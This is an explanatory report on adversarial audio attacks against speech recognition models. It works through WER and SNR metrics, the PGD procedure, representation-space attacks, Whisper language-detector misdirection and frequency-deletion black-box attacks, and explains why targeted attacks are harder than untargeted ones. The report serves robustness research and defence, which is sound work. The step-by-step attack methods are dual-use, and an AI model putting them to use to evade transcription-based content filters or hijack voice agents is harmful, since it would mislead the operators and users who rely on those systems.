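# Why targeted adversarial attacks on speech recognition are harder to build than untargeted ones

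## Speech recognisers, adversarial audio and how attacks are measured

A speech recogniser is a computer model that turns recorded speech into text. It is used in dictation software, video captions, call transcription and voice assistants. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that adding a faint signal to a recording could make a recogniser transcribe it as any phrase they chose, while a listener would notice almost nothing. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example and the added signal a perturbation.

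An untargeted attack on a speech recogniser succeeds if it causes any badly wrong transcript, while a targeted attack must produce a specific sentence that the attacker chose beforehand. The usual view is that targeted attacks are harder to build, and Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, call untargeted attacks "much easier". How much easier depends on the recogniser, on what the attacker knows about it, and partly on how success is measured.

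### From recording to text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers called samples. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of the recogniser DeepSpeech, which takes 16,000 samples a second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Three seconds of speech contain 48,000 samples.

The recogniser first cuts this list into short frames, 50 a second in DeepSpeech, and works out which frequencies each frame contains. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes the usual steps. A Fourier transform splits the frame into frequencies, a filter weights them roughly as the human ear does, a logarithm compresses the loudness, and a last transform keeps the components that carry most of the information.

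A neural network then assigns each frame a probability for every symbol. DeepSpeech has 28 symbols: the 26 letters, the space, and a "blank" that stands for no letter. The three-second recording is now a table of 150 frames by 28 symbols, which the recogniser still has to turn into text.

That last step is decoding. An alignment is a choice of one symbol for each frame. To turn an alignment into text, the decoder merges runs of the same symbol and then deletes the blanks. If the blank is written as an underscore, "d d o _ o r r" becomes "door". Without the blank, the two o's would merge and the result would be "dor".

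Greedy decoding picks the most likely symbol in each frame. It is fast, but it can miss the most likely text, because many alignments lead to the same text and their probabilities add up. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the letter "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank ("_") has probability 0.6. Greedy decoding picks two blanks (probability 0.36) and returns an empty transcript. But the three alignments that give "a", which are "a a", "a _" and "_ a", have a total probability of 0.64. Beam search keeps several candidate texts as it moves through the frames, so it is more likely to find "a".

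Frame-wise models of this sort usually learn with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss that adds up the alignments of a text in this way. Given the audio, they predict each frame's symbol independently of the symbols for other frames. OpenAI's Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is instead an encoder-decoder model, and it takes up to 30 seconds of audio at once. Its encoder turns the audio into an internal representation, and its decoder writes the text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, conditioning each token on the audio and the tokens before it. The decoder stops when it produces a special end token. A third design, the transducer, also conditions each symbol on the earlier ones but moves through the audio frame by frame, which suits live transcription, as *Automatic Speech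 Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) explains.

All of these are in current use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking whose published counts run to 27 March 2026, lists 32 open models with a Transformer decoder, 12 with a large language model as decoder, 26 with CTC and 8 with a transducer, counting some hybrids twice. Models that generate text token by token lead on accuracy. The best CTC model ranks 34th for English, though it runs about five times as fast as the top-ranked model.

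### What the attacker adds, knows and wants

The original recording is a list of numbers, $x$, and the perturbation is a second list of the same length, $\delta$. The recogniser receives their sample-by-sample sum, $x + \delta$. The attacker has to find a small $\delta$ that changes the transcript.

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can use them to compute the gradient of a loss. The loss measures how far the model's output is from a given text, and its gradient gives, for each sample of the recording, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. Carlini and Wagner computed this gradient back through the network and the frequency analysis to the raw audio, which has 16,000 samples per second.

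With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Abdullah and colleagues distinguish systems that return only a transcript from those that also return probabilities, and they note that queries cost money and that too many may alert the owner. They also describe an attacker with no access at all, such as a caller who knows only that a surveillance system will transcribe the call. Other work uses "black-box" for mixed cases. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who never queries the target but has the weights of the public model from which its owner fine-tuned it. This attacker relies on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model also works on another.

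The two goals are easiest to see on one sentence. Suppose a speaker says "please lock the front door". An untargeted attacker pushes the loss on this true text up, and will take "police look the found door" or any other nonsense. A targeted attacker chooses a text, say "open every window right now", and pushes the loss on that text down until the recogniser writes it. In symbols, with $f$ for the model, $L$ for the loss, $y$ for the true text, $t$ for the target and $\varepsilon$ for the permitted size:

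$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y) \qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), t)$$

Both targeted and untargeted attacks can do damage. In their Whisper study, Olivier and Raj imagine an online platform that transcribes uploads to filter out hateful speech. An untargeted attack would get a hateful recording past the filter, and a targeted one would make the filter block a harmless recording. Carlini and Wagner had earlier seen less use for untargeted attacks, remarking that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker. That is true of a one-letter error, but hardly of a transcript with every second word wrong.

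Researchers often use "denial of service", a term from network security, for an untargeted attack that makes the transcript too wrong to use. *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the term for a perturbation that delays an encoder-decoder model's end token, so that the model keeps computing for up to 40 times as long as it does on the original recording. This report compares targeted attacks with the first kind.

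### Measuring success

Plain accuracy does not suit transcripts, because the output and the correct text can differ in length, as Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*. The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). One counts the fewest word substitutions $S$, deletions $D$ and insertions $I$ that separate the transcript from a reference text, and divides by the number of words $N$ in the reference:

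$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Everything then depends on which text serves as the reference. Against the true text, a high WER means that an untargeted attack has worked. Against the target, a low WER means that a targeted attack has worked, or nearly. The invented door sentence and its target have five words each, so each error counts for 20 points:

| Transcript under attack | WER against the true text | WER against the target | Exact match with the target |
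|---|---|---|---|
| police look the found door | 60% | 100% | no |
| peas look at the far end of the road or | 180% | 200% | no |
| open every window write now | 100% | 20% | no |
| open every window right now | 100% | 0% | yes |

In the first row, three of the five words are wrong ("police", "look", "found"), so the WER is 3/5. WER can exceed 100%, as in the second row, where the ten-word transcript shares only "the" with the true text. That makes four substitutions and five insertions, or 9/5. The third row is a complete success for an attacker who wanted to deny service, but a failure by exact match for one who wanted the target.

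Real experiments often give results like those in the third row. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) ran targeted attacks in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*. Against their undefended recogniser, with one limit on the size of the perturbation and 500 optimisation steps, the WER was 97.8% against the true text and 40.7% against the target. The transcripts kept almost nothing of the original speech, but on average two in five words of the intended sentence were still wrong.

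Most authors therefore count exact matches for targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner report success only if the transcript has no misspellings or extra characters. Olivier and Raj apply the same rule to Whisper and say they also require the perturbation to stay below a certain loudness (a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, a unit explained below). However, their successful attacks on the two largest multilingual models average 29.5 and 26.6 decibels, which appears to conflict with the loudness requirement.

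Untargeted attacks have no such natural finishing line. Abdullah and colleagues count any transcript other than the correct one as a win, so "sentense" would qualify, and since it is one word of two it would even score a WER of 50%. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) gives the share of recordings whose WER rises by at least a set amount. Nafez and colleagues average the WER over many recordings and look for a large rise. For a sense of scale, Olivier and Raj consider captions with a WER of 45% unsatisfactory. A success rate for untargeted attacks thus means little until one knows the threshold behind it. (The abbreviations do not help, since "ASR" stands for both "automatic speech recognition" and "attack success rate", sometimes in the same paper.)

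The figures for untargeted attacks need two corrections. First, a recogniser makes mistakes without any attack, so *SoundBreak* (2026) reports the change in WER along with the WER itself. Second, a naive count treats "zero" and "0" as different words, so an attack that only changed the formatting could look destructive. Radford and colleagues saw WER fall by up to half on some datasets once they had standardised such differences, and the Open ASR Leaderboard strips punctuation and capitals before counting.

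### Measuring the size of the perturbation

An attacker who can add unlimited noise can ruin any transcript, so an attack's success rate needs to be reported with the loudness of the added noise. Researchers measure this loudness in two ways, both in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the perturbation:

$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

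where $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of all squared samples. An SNR of 40 dB means that the logarithm is 2 and the ratio 100: on average (in the root-mean-square sense) the speech has 100 times the amplitude of the perturbation, and 10,000 times its energy. At 20 dB the amplitude ratio is only 10. Higher means quieter. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, put the 20 inside the logarithm, which must be a slip, since a ratio of 100 would then come out as 3.3 dB and their own rule for setting the size limit fits only the formula above. As rough guides they take 20 dB as noise that does not disturb comprehension and 30 to 40 dB as imperceptible.

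Carlini and Wagner instead compare peaks. They take the largest sample of the perturbation and the largest sample of the speech, convert both to decibels and subtract:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \max_i |\delta_i| - 20 \log_{10} \max_i |x_i|$$

This relative peak level is negative when the perturbation's peak is lower than the speech's, and a more negative level means a quieter perturbation. At −40 dB, the perturbation's peak is a hundredth of the speech's.

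Relative peak level compares only the largest samples of the perturbation and the recording, while SNR takes in every sample, so reading −40 dB as an SNR of 40 dB is wrong, and the error is often large. For example, a recording might have a peak of 10,000 and a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 1,000; a wide gap between the two is normal because speech has pauses and soft sounds. If every sample of the perturbation is either +100 or −100, its relative peak level is −40 dB, but the SNR is 20 dB, since 1,000 is only ten times 100. If the perturbation is instead a click that lasts for a hundredth of the recording, with samples of ±1,000 and silence elsewhere, its energy is the same and the SNR is still 20 dB, but the relative peak level rises to −20 dB. Converting one figure into the other requires the waveforms, or at least the peak and typical amplitude of both signals.

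Limiting the perturbation's peak can guarantee a minimum SNR. Nafez and colleagues want at least 27 dB, so they cap every sample of the perturbation at the typical amplitude of the recording divided by 22.4, which is 27 dB written as a ratio. For the recording above, the cap is about 45, and a perturbation at that cap would have a relative peak level of −47 dB. The cap has to scale with the recording's amplitude because a fixed cap gives loud speech a better SNR than quiet speech. Olivier and Raj used fixed caps for some of their attacks on Whisper, so they could state the matching SNRs only as averages of about 38 dB for a cap of 0.005 and 49 dB for 0.0015.

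Neither number measures what a person hears. A click and a steady hiss with the same SNR sound very different, and loud speech can mask a noise that would be obvious in a pause. Some recent studies therefore use listener ratings as well. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which tests adversarial sounds played through the air in rooms and cars, reports both their SNR and people's ratings of how natural and how unusual they seem.

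## Why one exact transcript is harder to reach than any wrong one

A targeted attack usually achieves the untargeted goal as well. An attacker who turns "please lock the front door" into "open every window right now" has also left the speaker with a useless transcript. An untargeted attacker can therefore use almost every perturbation that would work for a targeted one, and many more. Huynh and colleagues likewise write that an untargeted attack has more options to mislead the model.

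### The inequality between the two goals

This can be stated exactly. Let $C(x+\delta)$ be the transcript of the perturbed recording, $y$ the true text and $t$ a target. Define two sizes:

$$D_{\text{any}}(w) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{WER of } C(x+\delta) \text{ against } y \text{ is at least } w\}$$

$$D(t) = \min\{\|\delta\| : C(x+\delta) = t\}$$

$D_{\text{any}}(w)$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that pushes the WER to $w$ or beyond, and $D(t)$ is the size of the smallest one that yields the target exactly. (If no perturbation yields $t$, then $D(t)$ is infinite.) The claim is:

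$$\text{if the WER of } t \text{ against } y \text{ is at least } w, \text{ then } D_{\text{any}}(w) \le D(t)$$

This holds because $t$ has a WER of at least $w$, so the smallest perturbation that yields $t$ is one of the candidates for $D_{\text{any}}(w)$. Since $D_{\text{any}}(w)$ is the minimum size over all candidates, it cannot exceed the size of that perturbation.

The same reasoning shows that $D_{\text{any}}(w)$ equals the smallest $D(t)$ among all targets that are wrong enough. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), a study of image classifiers, describes an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the closest. The gap between the two goals is therefore how much farther away the attacker's chosen transcript is than the nearest one that is wrong enough.

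The inequality is useful to a defender because if no perturbation below a given size can raise the WER to $w$ or higher, none below that size can produce a target transcript with a WER that high. Nafez and colleagues (2026) use this argument to justify studying only untargeted attacks, but they say that their own defence has no such guarantee and that they did not test it on targeted attacks.

The target "Please lock the back door" differs from the true sentence by one word, a WER of 20%. If denial of service means a WER of at least 50%, this $t$ does not meet the condition, and the inequality does not cover it. Replacing "front" with "back" might well take a smaller perturbation than garbling three words, so a targeted attack can be the easier of the two when the attacker wants only a small change.

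The threshold $w$ also affects how large the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks appears. As $w$ rises, fewer transcripts qualify, so $D_{\text{any}}(w)$ can only stay the same or grow. One wrong letter, as in "please lick the front door", does not deny anyone the service, whereas a WER of 60% requires errors in three of the five words. Joshi and colleagues were describing attacks at a low $w$ when they wrote in 2022 that untargeted attacks simply induce transcription errors and are of less concern, as were Carlini and Wagner with their misspelling "sentense". Using a single misspelling as the baseline will overstate how much harder targeted attacks are than denial of service.

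The inequality doesn't determine the size of the gap, and researchers have disagreed about it. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) found targeted attacks "much more challenging" on speech recognisers than on vision systems. Their method could reach only targets that sounded like the original phrase, according to Carlini and Wagner, who published an attack without that restriction a year later. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) described a smaller gap, writing that targeted attacks typically need "slightly larger perturbations" than denial-of-service attacks.

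### Counting the possible outputs

One common explanation is that a recogniser has so many possible outputs. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, compare speech with CIFAR10, a set of small photographs that a classifier sorts into ten categories. A targeted attack there has to hit one label of ten. Even if a recogniser wrote only five-word texts, from an English vocabulary of 170,000 words, there would be

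$$170{,}000^5 \approx 10^{26}$$

possible outputs. The number of alignments is larger still: for three seconds of audio in DeepSpeech it is $28^{150}$, a number with 218 digits.

If a perturbed recording produced a random five-word text, the text would almost certainly be wrong, and it would match the target about once in $10^{26}$ tries. These odds are a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to guess, but an attacker with white-box access can use the gradient to move towards the target. Olivier and colleagues use the number of possible texts to explain why targeted perturbations so rarely transfer from one speech model to another. In their own image test, white-box success stayed above 95% as they made the target more demanding.

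Having more possible outputs also does not by itself make a target harder to reach. Adding a million words to a recogniser's dictionary that it never has reason to write would multiply the number of possible texts, but it would not move any existing target further away. The number of outputs matters only if the additional ones crowd the space around the recording, or if each symbol of the target has to outscore more alternatives. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018), a study of models that read printed text, refers to the second effect when it states that "larger alphabets make targeted attacks harder".

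Image classifiers allow a rough check, since their labels are few enough to attack one by one. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner measured the smallest perturbation they could find for the nearest wrong label, for a random one and for the hardest one. The sizes below are Euclidean distances, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Image task | Labels | Nearest wrong label | Random wrong label | Hardest wrong label |
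|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

Carlini and Wagner warn that the absolute sizes are not comparable between rows, because the image sizes and the models differ. The ratios within a row are more informative. Reaching a random target takes a change 1.3 times as large as reaching the nearest one on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR and 3 times on ImageNet. For ImageNet they tried only 100 of the labels per image, so the true nearest label may be closer still. ImageNet, with a thousand labels, has the widest gap, which fits the counting argument, but MNIST and CIFAR also differ from each other even though both have ten labels.

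The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks varies much more across other image models. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) set a perturbation limit for each of six models, at the point where the best available attack left about 50% accuracy. For one digit classifier, the limit was 0.33 for untargeted attacks and 0.35 for targeted ones, which is 6% higher. For a model with a defence called logit pairing, the limits were 0.0015 and 0.04, so the targeted limit was 27 times as high. The number of labels cannot explain this variation, because a third model, ResNet-50, has as many labels as the logit pairing model but a ratio of only about 3.

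The nearest thing to a direct counterexample is an attack by Cisse and colleagues on a model that marks the position of a person's joints in a photograph, where the number of possible outputs is also enormous. Making half the joints wrong required a perturbation of 0.0037 (the root-mean-square change per pixel), and moving half of them to the positions of a different, chosen pose required 0.0049, about a third more. With a more conventional loss, the figures were 0.0048 and 0.0050. Matching half a pose is a much looser requirement than producing an exact sentence, though, so the experiment does not show whether the difference would be as small for speech.

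### Near and far targets

Some of the $10^{26}$ five-word texts lie much closer to a given recording than others. Silence is an easy target, as Carlini and Wagner found in 2018, and so are phrases that sound like the original. Ordinary English is also closer than random words if the recogniser has learned to give it a higher probability. Olivier and colleagues used real sentences as targets, such as "what can this mean she said to herself", and scored each attack as 100% minus the WER against the target. When they added a language model, which rates familiar word sequences as more likely, to the two recognisers that they attacked directly, the score rose from 80% to 88% on one and from 77% to 87% on the other. The language model corrected mistakes that the attack had left in the transcript.

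Long or unusual target transcripts are harder to reach. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a single sound to play before any recording, so that an encoder-decoder recogniser would write a fixed text. The attack succeeded less often when the target was longer or used rare words, such as "carpe diem". A ten-word line based on Hamlet's soliloquy worked on about 2% of recordings, and a 26-word sentence about Sisyphus worked on none. A universal perturbation is harder to make than one for a single recording, so these rates are a poor guide to single-recording attacks, but they do show that success can vary greatly between targets with the same model and method.

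Speech recognition models have so many possible outputs that some small change to the audio will probably produce a wrong transcript, but that transcript is unlikely to be the one the attacker wants. How much the audio must change to produce the attacker's transcript depends on the recording, the target text and the model, so some targeted attacks are harder than others.

### Every frame has to be right

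Another reason is how a CTC recogniser turns frames into text. A recording with three frames and a model with three symbols, "a", "b" and the blank ("_"), have $3^3 = 27$ possible alignments. If the model uses greedy decoding and its most likely symbols for the three frames are "a a _", the transcript is "a".

The attacker can change one frame in six ways. Three of them alter the text: "b a _" gives "ba", while "a b _" and "a a b" both give "ab". The other three ("_ a _", "a _ _" and "a a a") still decode to "a". An untargeted attacker can pick whichever of the three useful changes is easiest. If a targeted attacker wants "bab", only one of the 27 alignments, "b a b", produces it, so the first and third frames have to change while the second stays the same.

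The full list of texts shows that being targeted is not enough to make an attack hard:

| Text | Alignments that give it | Fewest frames to change from "a a _" |
|---|---|---|
| a (the original) | 6 | 0 |
| ab | 5 | 1 |
| ba | 5 | 1 |
| b | 6 | 2 |
| (empty) | 1 | 2 |
| aa | 1 | 2 |
| aba | 1 | 2 |
| bab | 1 | 2 |
| bb | 1 | 3 |

An attacker who wants "ab" needs no more changes than one who would accept any error. "bb" takes more changes to reach than "bab", although it is shorter, because it needs a blank between its two letters.

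In a real model, greedy decoding returns a particular alignment only if the chosen symbol scores higher than the 27 others in every frame. Over 150 frames, that makes 4,050 comparisons that must all hold at once, and reversing just one can make the text wrong. The targeted attacker has some slack, since most texts have many alignments and any of them will do. But DeepSpeech passes information from each frame to the next, so a perturbation that changes the first and third frames will usually disturb the second, and the attacker has to compensate.

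Encoder-decoder models have no such alignment, but a targeted attack must still get every token right. Whisper selects each token from a vocabulary of more than 50,000, as Nafez and colleagues note, and an exact match requires the correct token at every step, including the one that ends the transcript.

Small error rates add up quickly under such a rule. If each character of a 30-character target comes out right with probability 0.99, and the characters are independent, the whole sentence is right with probability

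$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

If a targeted attack gets each character right with probability 0.97, it gets all 30 characters of a transcript right with probability $0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$. The same arithmetic helps an untargeted attacker. If each character of the true text survives with probability 0.9, a five-letter word survives with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Damaging a tenth of the characters would therefore leave about 41% of such words wrong, close to the level at which Olivier and Raj considered captions unsatisfactory.

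Olivier and colleagues scored their 2022 white-box attacks by both character and word. On one large model, the attack scored 97.1% against the target by character but 88.6% by word. On a smaller model, the scores were 96.4% and 84.7%. If character errors were independent and words had five letters, the word scores would be about 86% and 83%, so the errors seem to cluster slightly, which helps the targeted attacker. In a separate test at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, their perturbations scored 87% to 88% against the target by word on the two models they attacked directly. The same recordings scored 100% as denial of service.

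Targeted attacks can exceed these scores. Olivier and colleagues designed their perturbations to transfer to other models, which they say made the direct attack weaker. An attacker can also raise the per-character probability by continuing to optimise until a wrong letter is right. Carlini and Wagner did so in 2018 and matched every one of their targets exactly. Because the per-character probabilities compound, a targeted attack can get nearly every letter right and still fail, and correcting the remaining letters takes extra work.

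### One gradient step is rarely enough

How much work depends on the shape of the loss between the original recording and the target. Near the original, the loss behaves almost like a straight slope. If $g$ is its gradient with respect to the samples, then a small perturbation changes the loss by about $g \cdot \delta$. When no sample may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the best single step towards a target shifts every sample by exactly $\varepsilon$, against the sign of its gradient:

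$$\delta = -\varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted fall in the loss} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

A tiny shift in each audio sample can add up to a large change in the model's output. An untargeted attacker shifts the samples in the direction that increases the loss on the true transcript. The fast gradient sign method does this with only one gradient computation.

The prediction holds only as long as the slope stays the same. Carlini and Wagner tested this on DeepSpeech by first finding a working targeted perturbation through iterative optimisation. They then measured the CTC loss on the target along two straight lines from the original recording, one leading to the known adversarial example and the other going equally far in the direction of the single gradient step. The loss initially fell faster along the gradient direction but then levelled off, while along the other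 line it kept falling to below 10, the point at which the transcript matched the target. A suitable perturbation therefore existed within that distance, but the initial gradient did not point to it. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the frequency analysis and to the recurrent network, which applies its layers repeatedly from frame to frame.

"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" reports that a single gradient step could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a phrase but could not produce a chosen one. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong transcript, so it doesn't matter where the step ends. A targeted attacker has to reach one particular transcript, usually beyond the region where the first gradient is a good guide, and so has to recompute the gradient along the way.

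Single-step targeted attacks mostly fail on images too, so their failure is not peculiar to speech. Carlini and Wagner present the failure on speech as preliminary evidence that audio differs from images, but in their own earlier ImageNet tests, a single gradient step produced some wrong label for 100% of the images, a random target label for 2%, and the least likely label for none. Repeated small steps raised the last two rates to 99% and 98%, which suggests that an attacker with access to the gradients can mostly overcome the failure with more computation.

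A single-step attack does not always make a recogniser unusable. Carlini and Wagner gave no WER for the errors their single-step attack caused, and a misspelling would have counted as an error. Huynh and colleagues' 2022 survey describes a more informative comparison by Zelasko and colleagues, in which the single-step method raised the WER of DeepSpeech2, a successor of DeepSpeech, by 78%, but that of a Transformer recogniser by only 7%.

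## How untargeted attacks garble a transcript

The standard untargeted attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), replaces one large gradient step with many small ones. The attacker needs the model's weights, the recording and the text of what the speaker said. (Without that text, the recogniser's own transcript of the unaltered recording will usually do, since it gets most words right.)

### Raising the loss on the true text

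The attacker starts with a perturbation of zero, or a little random noise, and repeats four operations:

1. Run the recogniser on the recording plus the current perturbation, and compute the loss on the true text.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the audio samples.
3. Move every sample of the perturbation a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the perturbation is now too large, shrink it to the permitted size.

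Nafez and colleagues give the usual formula, which in the notation used so far is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_k), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the perturbation after $k$ rounds, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which does the shrinking in the fourth operation. Despite the word "descent" in the name, this version increases the loss.

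The projection depends on the kind of limit. If the limit is a cap of 45 on every sample and a step takes one sample to 52, the attacker sets that sample back to 45 and leaves the others alone. An SNR limit applies to the energy of the whole perturbation, so the attacker scales all samples together. If a step leaves the perturbation's RMS amplitude 25% above the limit, multiplying every sample by 0.8 brings it back to the limit.

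In their 2022 SNR-limited attacks on Whisper, Olivier and Raj ran 200 steps with a step size of a tenth of the limit. A perturbation can reach the limit in about ten steps. The attacker uses the remaining steps to try to raise the loss by changing the perturbation's shape while keeping its loudness roughly constant.

A small example shows what happens to the text. Suppose a CTC recogniser has two frames and three symbols, "a", "b" and the blank, and the true text is "a". For simplicity, both frames have the same probabilities. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the text's total probability over its three alignments:

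| Stage of the attack | "a" | "b" | Blank | Probability of the text "a" | Loss | Greedy transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.26 | a |
| After some steps | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.02 | a |
| After more steps | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.43 | b |

The transcript becomes "b", although "b" does not appear in the formula. The attacker only lowered the probability of "a", and the other outputs gained what it lost. If the blank had gained more than "b", the transcript would have been empty, which is just as good for denying service, so PGD needs no target.

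The attacker doesn't have to choose an alignment either. The loss covers every alignment of the true text, so raising it lowers their total probability, and it doesn't matter which symbol takes over in which frame. The attacker also doesn't have to inspect the output text to know when to stop. PGD runs for a fixed number of steps, and the projection keeps the perturbation within the limit throughout. The attacker can measure the WER once, at the end.

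For encoder-decoder models, the loss is the cross-entropy, which adds up how improbable each token of the true text is under the model, given the audio and the true tokens before it. When the attacked model transcribes the audio, it predicts each token from the audio and its own earlier output, so one early mistake can lead to others that the attacker did not have to cause separately.

In the 2021 experiments of *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, a 50-step PGD attack at an SNR of 25 dB raised the WER of an undefended DeepSpeech2 to 100%, the highest value the scoring allowed.

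PGD isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging perturbation, however. The loss is only a proxy for the WER. Between the first two rows of the table, the loss rises fourfold while the transcript stays the same. The loss also has no upper limit, so making a single word extremely unlikely can raise it as much as spoiling several. Following the gradient can also work poorly. When Olivier and Raj compared seven recognisers in 2022, encoder-decoder models made fewer errors under PGD than frame-wise models. Olivier and Raj suspect that the extra depth of the encoder-decoder models hampers the gradient search and that these models may not be more robust at all. One of them, a Transformer, made comparatively few errors under PGD but produced the attacker's exact sentence every time under a targeted attack with a stronger optimiser, so a low WER after PGD may only mean that the search failed.

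### Pushing the internal representation away

Some untargeted attacks do without the transcript altogether. Many recent recognisers start from a self-supervised model such as wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled speech to turn audio into internal representations, lists of numbers that describe each frame in context. Developers then fine-tune it to write text. Olivier and Raj attacked the model before that last stage, when it could not yet transcribe anything. With $c(x)$ for its representation of the recording, they used PGD to maximise

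$$\|c(x+\delta) - c(x)\|_2^2$$

This is the squared distance between the altered and the clean representation. (The search has to start from a small non-zero perturbation, because at $\delta = 0$ the distance is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.)

After 500 steps, the perturbations at 20 dB raised the WER of two recognisers fine-tuned from the attacked model from 6% to 82% and from 4% to 96%. At 30 dB, the WER rose to 29% and 49%. The same perturbations had little effect on a larger wav2vec 2.0 model with its own pretraining, whose WER reached only 10% at 20 dB. So the attacker can work without a transcript or even a recogniser, but needs the pretrained model from which the target recogniser was fine-tuned.

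Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, found that an attack on the representation was stronger than one aimed directly at the text. They ran both kinds for 300 steps at equal SNR on 918 recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English speech. The figures below are for WavLM, a self-supervised model whose training included overlapping voices. Its WER on the clean recordings was 4%.

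| SNR | Rise in WER from raising the CTC loss | Rise in WER from moving the representation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 84 points | 94 points |
| 10 dB | 46 points | 83 points |
| 20 dB | 20 points | 47 points |
| 30 dB | 8 points | 14 points |
| 40 dB | 3 points | 4 points |

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also counted the recordings whose WER reached at least 30% and rose by at least 20 percentage points. At 20 dB, the representation attack did this to 73% of recordings and the CTC attack to 28%. This may be because the distance grows with every frame that changes, while the CTC loss can rise steeply on a few symbols. Their results for wav2vec 2.0 are harder to use because, at 20 dB, the representation attack is far ahead by average WER but the CTC attack is far ahead by success rate. Two columns may have been swapped.

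Neither attack had much effect on WavLM at 30 and 40 dB, where a perturbation is hard to hear. DeepSpeech2 failed completely at 25 dB, so how quiet an untargeted attack can be depends heavily on the recogniser.

Representation attacks also suit an attacker who can't know the true text in advance. *GhostPrefix* uses one for its untargeted mode, where a single short sound has to garble whatever speech follows it. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) applies the idea to language models that accept speech. The perturbation pushes the audio tokens, the units in which the model receives sound, away from their clean values, so that a voice agent no longer recognises its user's command.

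### Fooling the language detector

An easier way to garble the output of Whisper's multilingual versions is to make them misidentify the language. Unless the user specifies a language, the model first detects one and then transcribes on that assumption. The detector is an ordinary classifier that makes one choice for the whole recording. In 2022, Olivier and Raj used PGD to push that choice to a wrong language without directly targeting the transcript. This is technically a targeted attack on the language label, but its effect on the text is untargeted.

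They needed only 30 steps and an SNR of 45 dB. They tested Whisper medium on 100 sentences in each of seven languages, with English, Tagalog and Serbian as the false languages. The damage was greatest where Whisper had seen little training data:

| True language | Effect of the attack on WER |
|---|---|
| Armenian, Lithuanian | rose above 100% |
| Czech, Danish, Indonesian | reached 75% or more in some cases |
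| Italian, English | rose by 16 to 60 points |

English recordings were unaffected when the false language was also English. For Armenian and Lithuanian, the transcripts were mostly a nonsensical mix of the true and false languages.

English speakers are thus the least exposed to this attack, although most attacks on speech recognisers have been designed for English. Users who know the language beforehand can also prevent the attack by setting the language by hand, which bypasses the detector. Whisper's English-only versions aren't vulnerable because they don't choose between languages.

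### Deleting the weak frequencies

The attacks described so far follow a gradient. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) presented one that doesn't in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*. They suspected that recognisers rely on faint parts of the speech signal that people can do without, and that removing those parts would ruin the transcript but not the sound. The attack is named after a recording of the words "no evil", which a recogniser transcribed as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

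The attacker uses a Fourier transform to split the recording into frequency components, sets every component below a chosen intensity threshold to zero, and turns the rest back into audio. If the transcript is still correct, the attacker raises the threshold to delete more. If it is wrong, the attacker lowers the threshold to restore some quality. Abdullah and colleagues halved the range of possible thresholds each time and settled on one within 15 queries. They needed no knowledge of the model beyond its transcripts.

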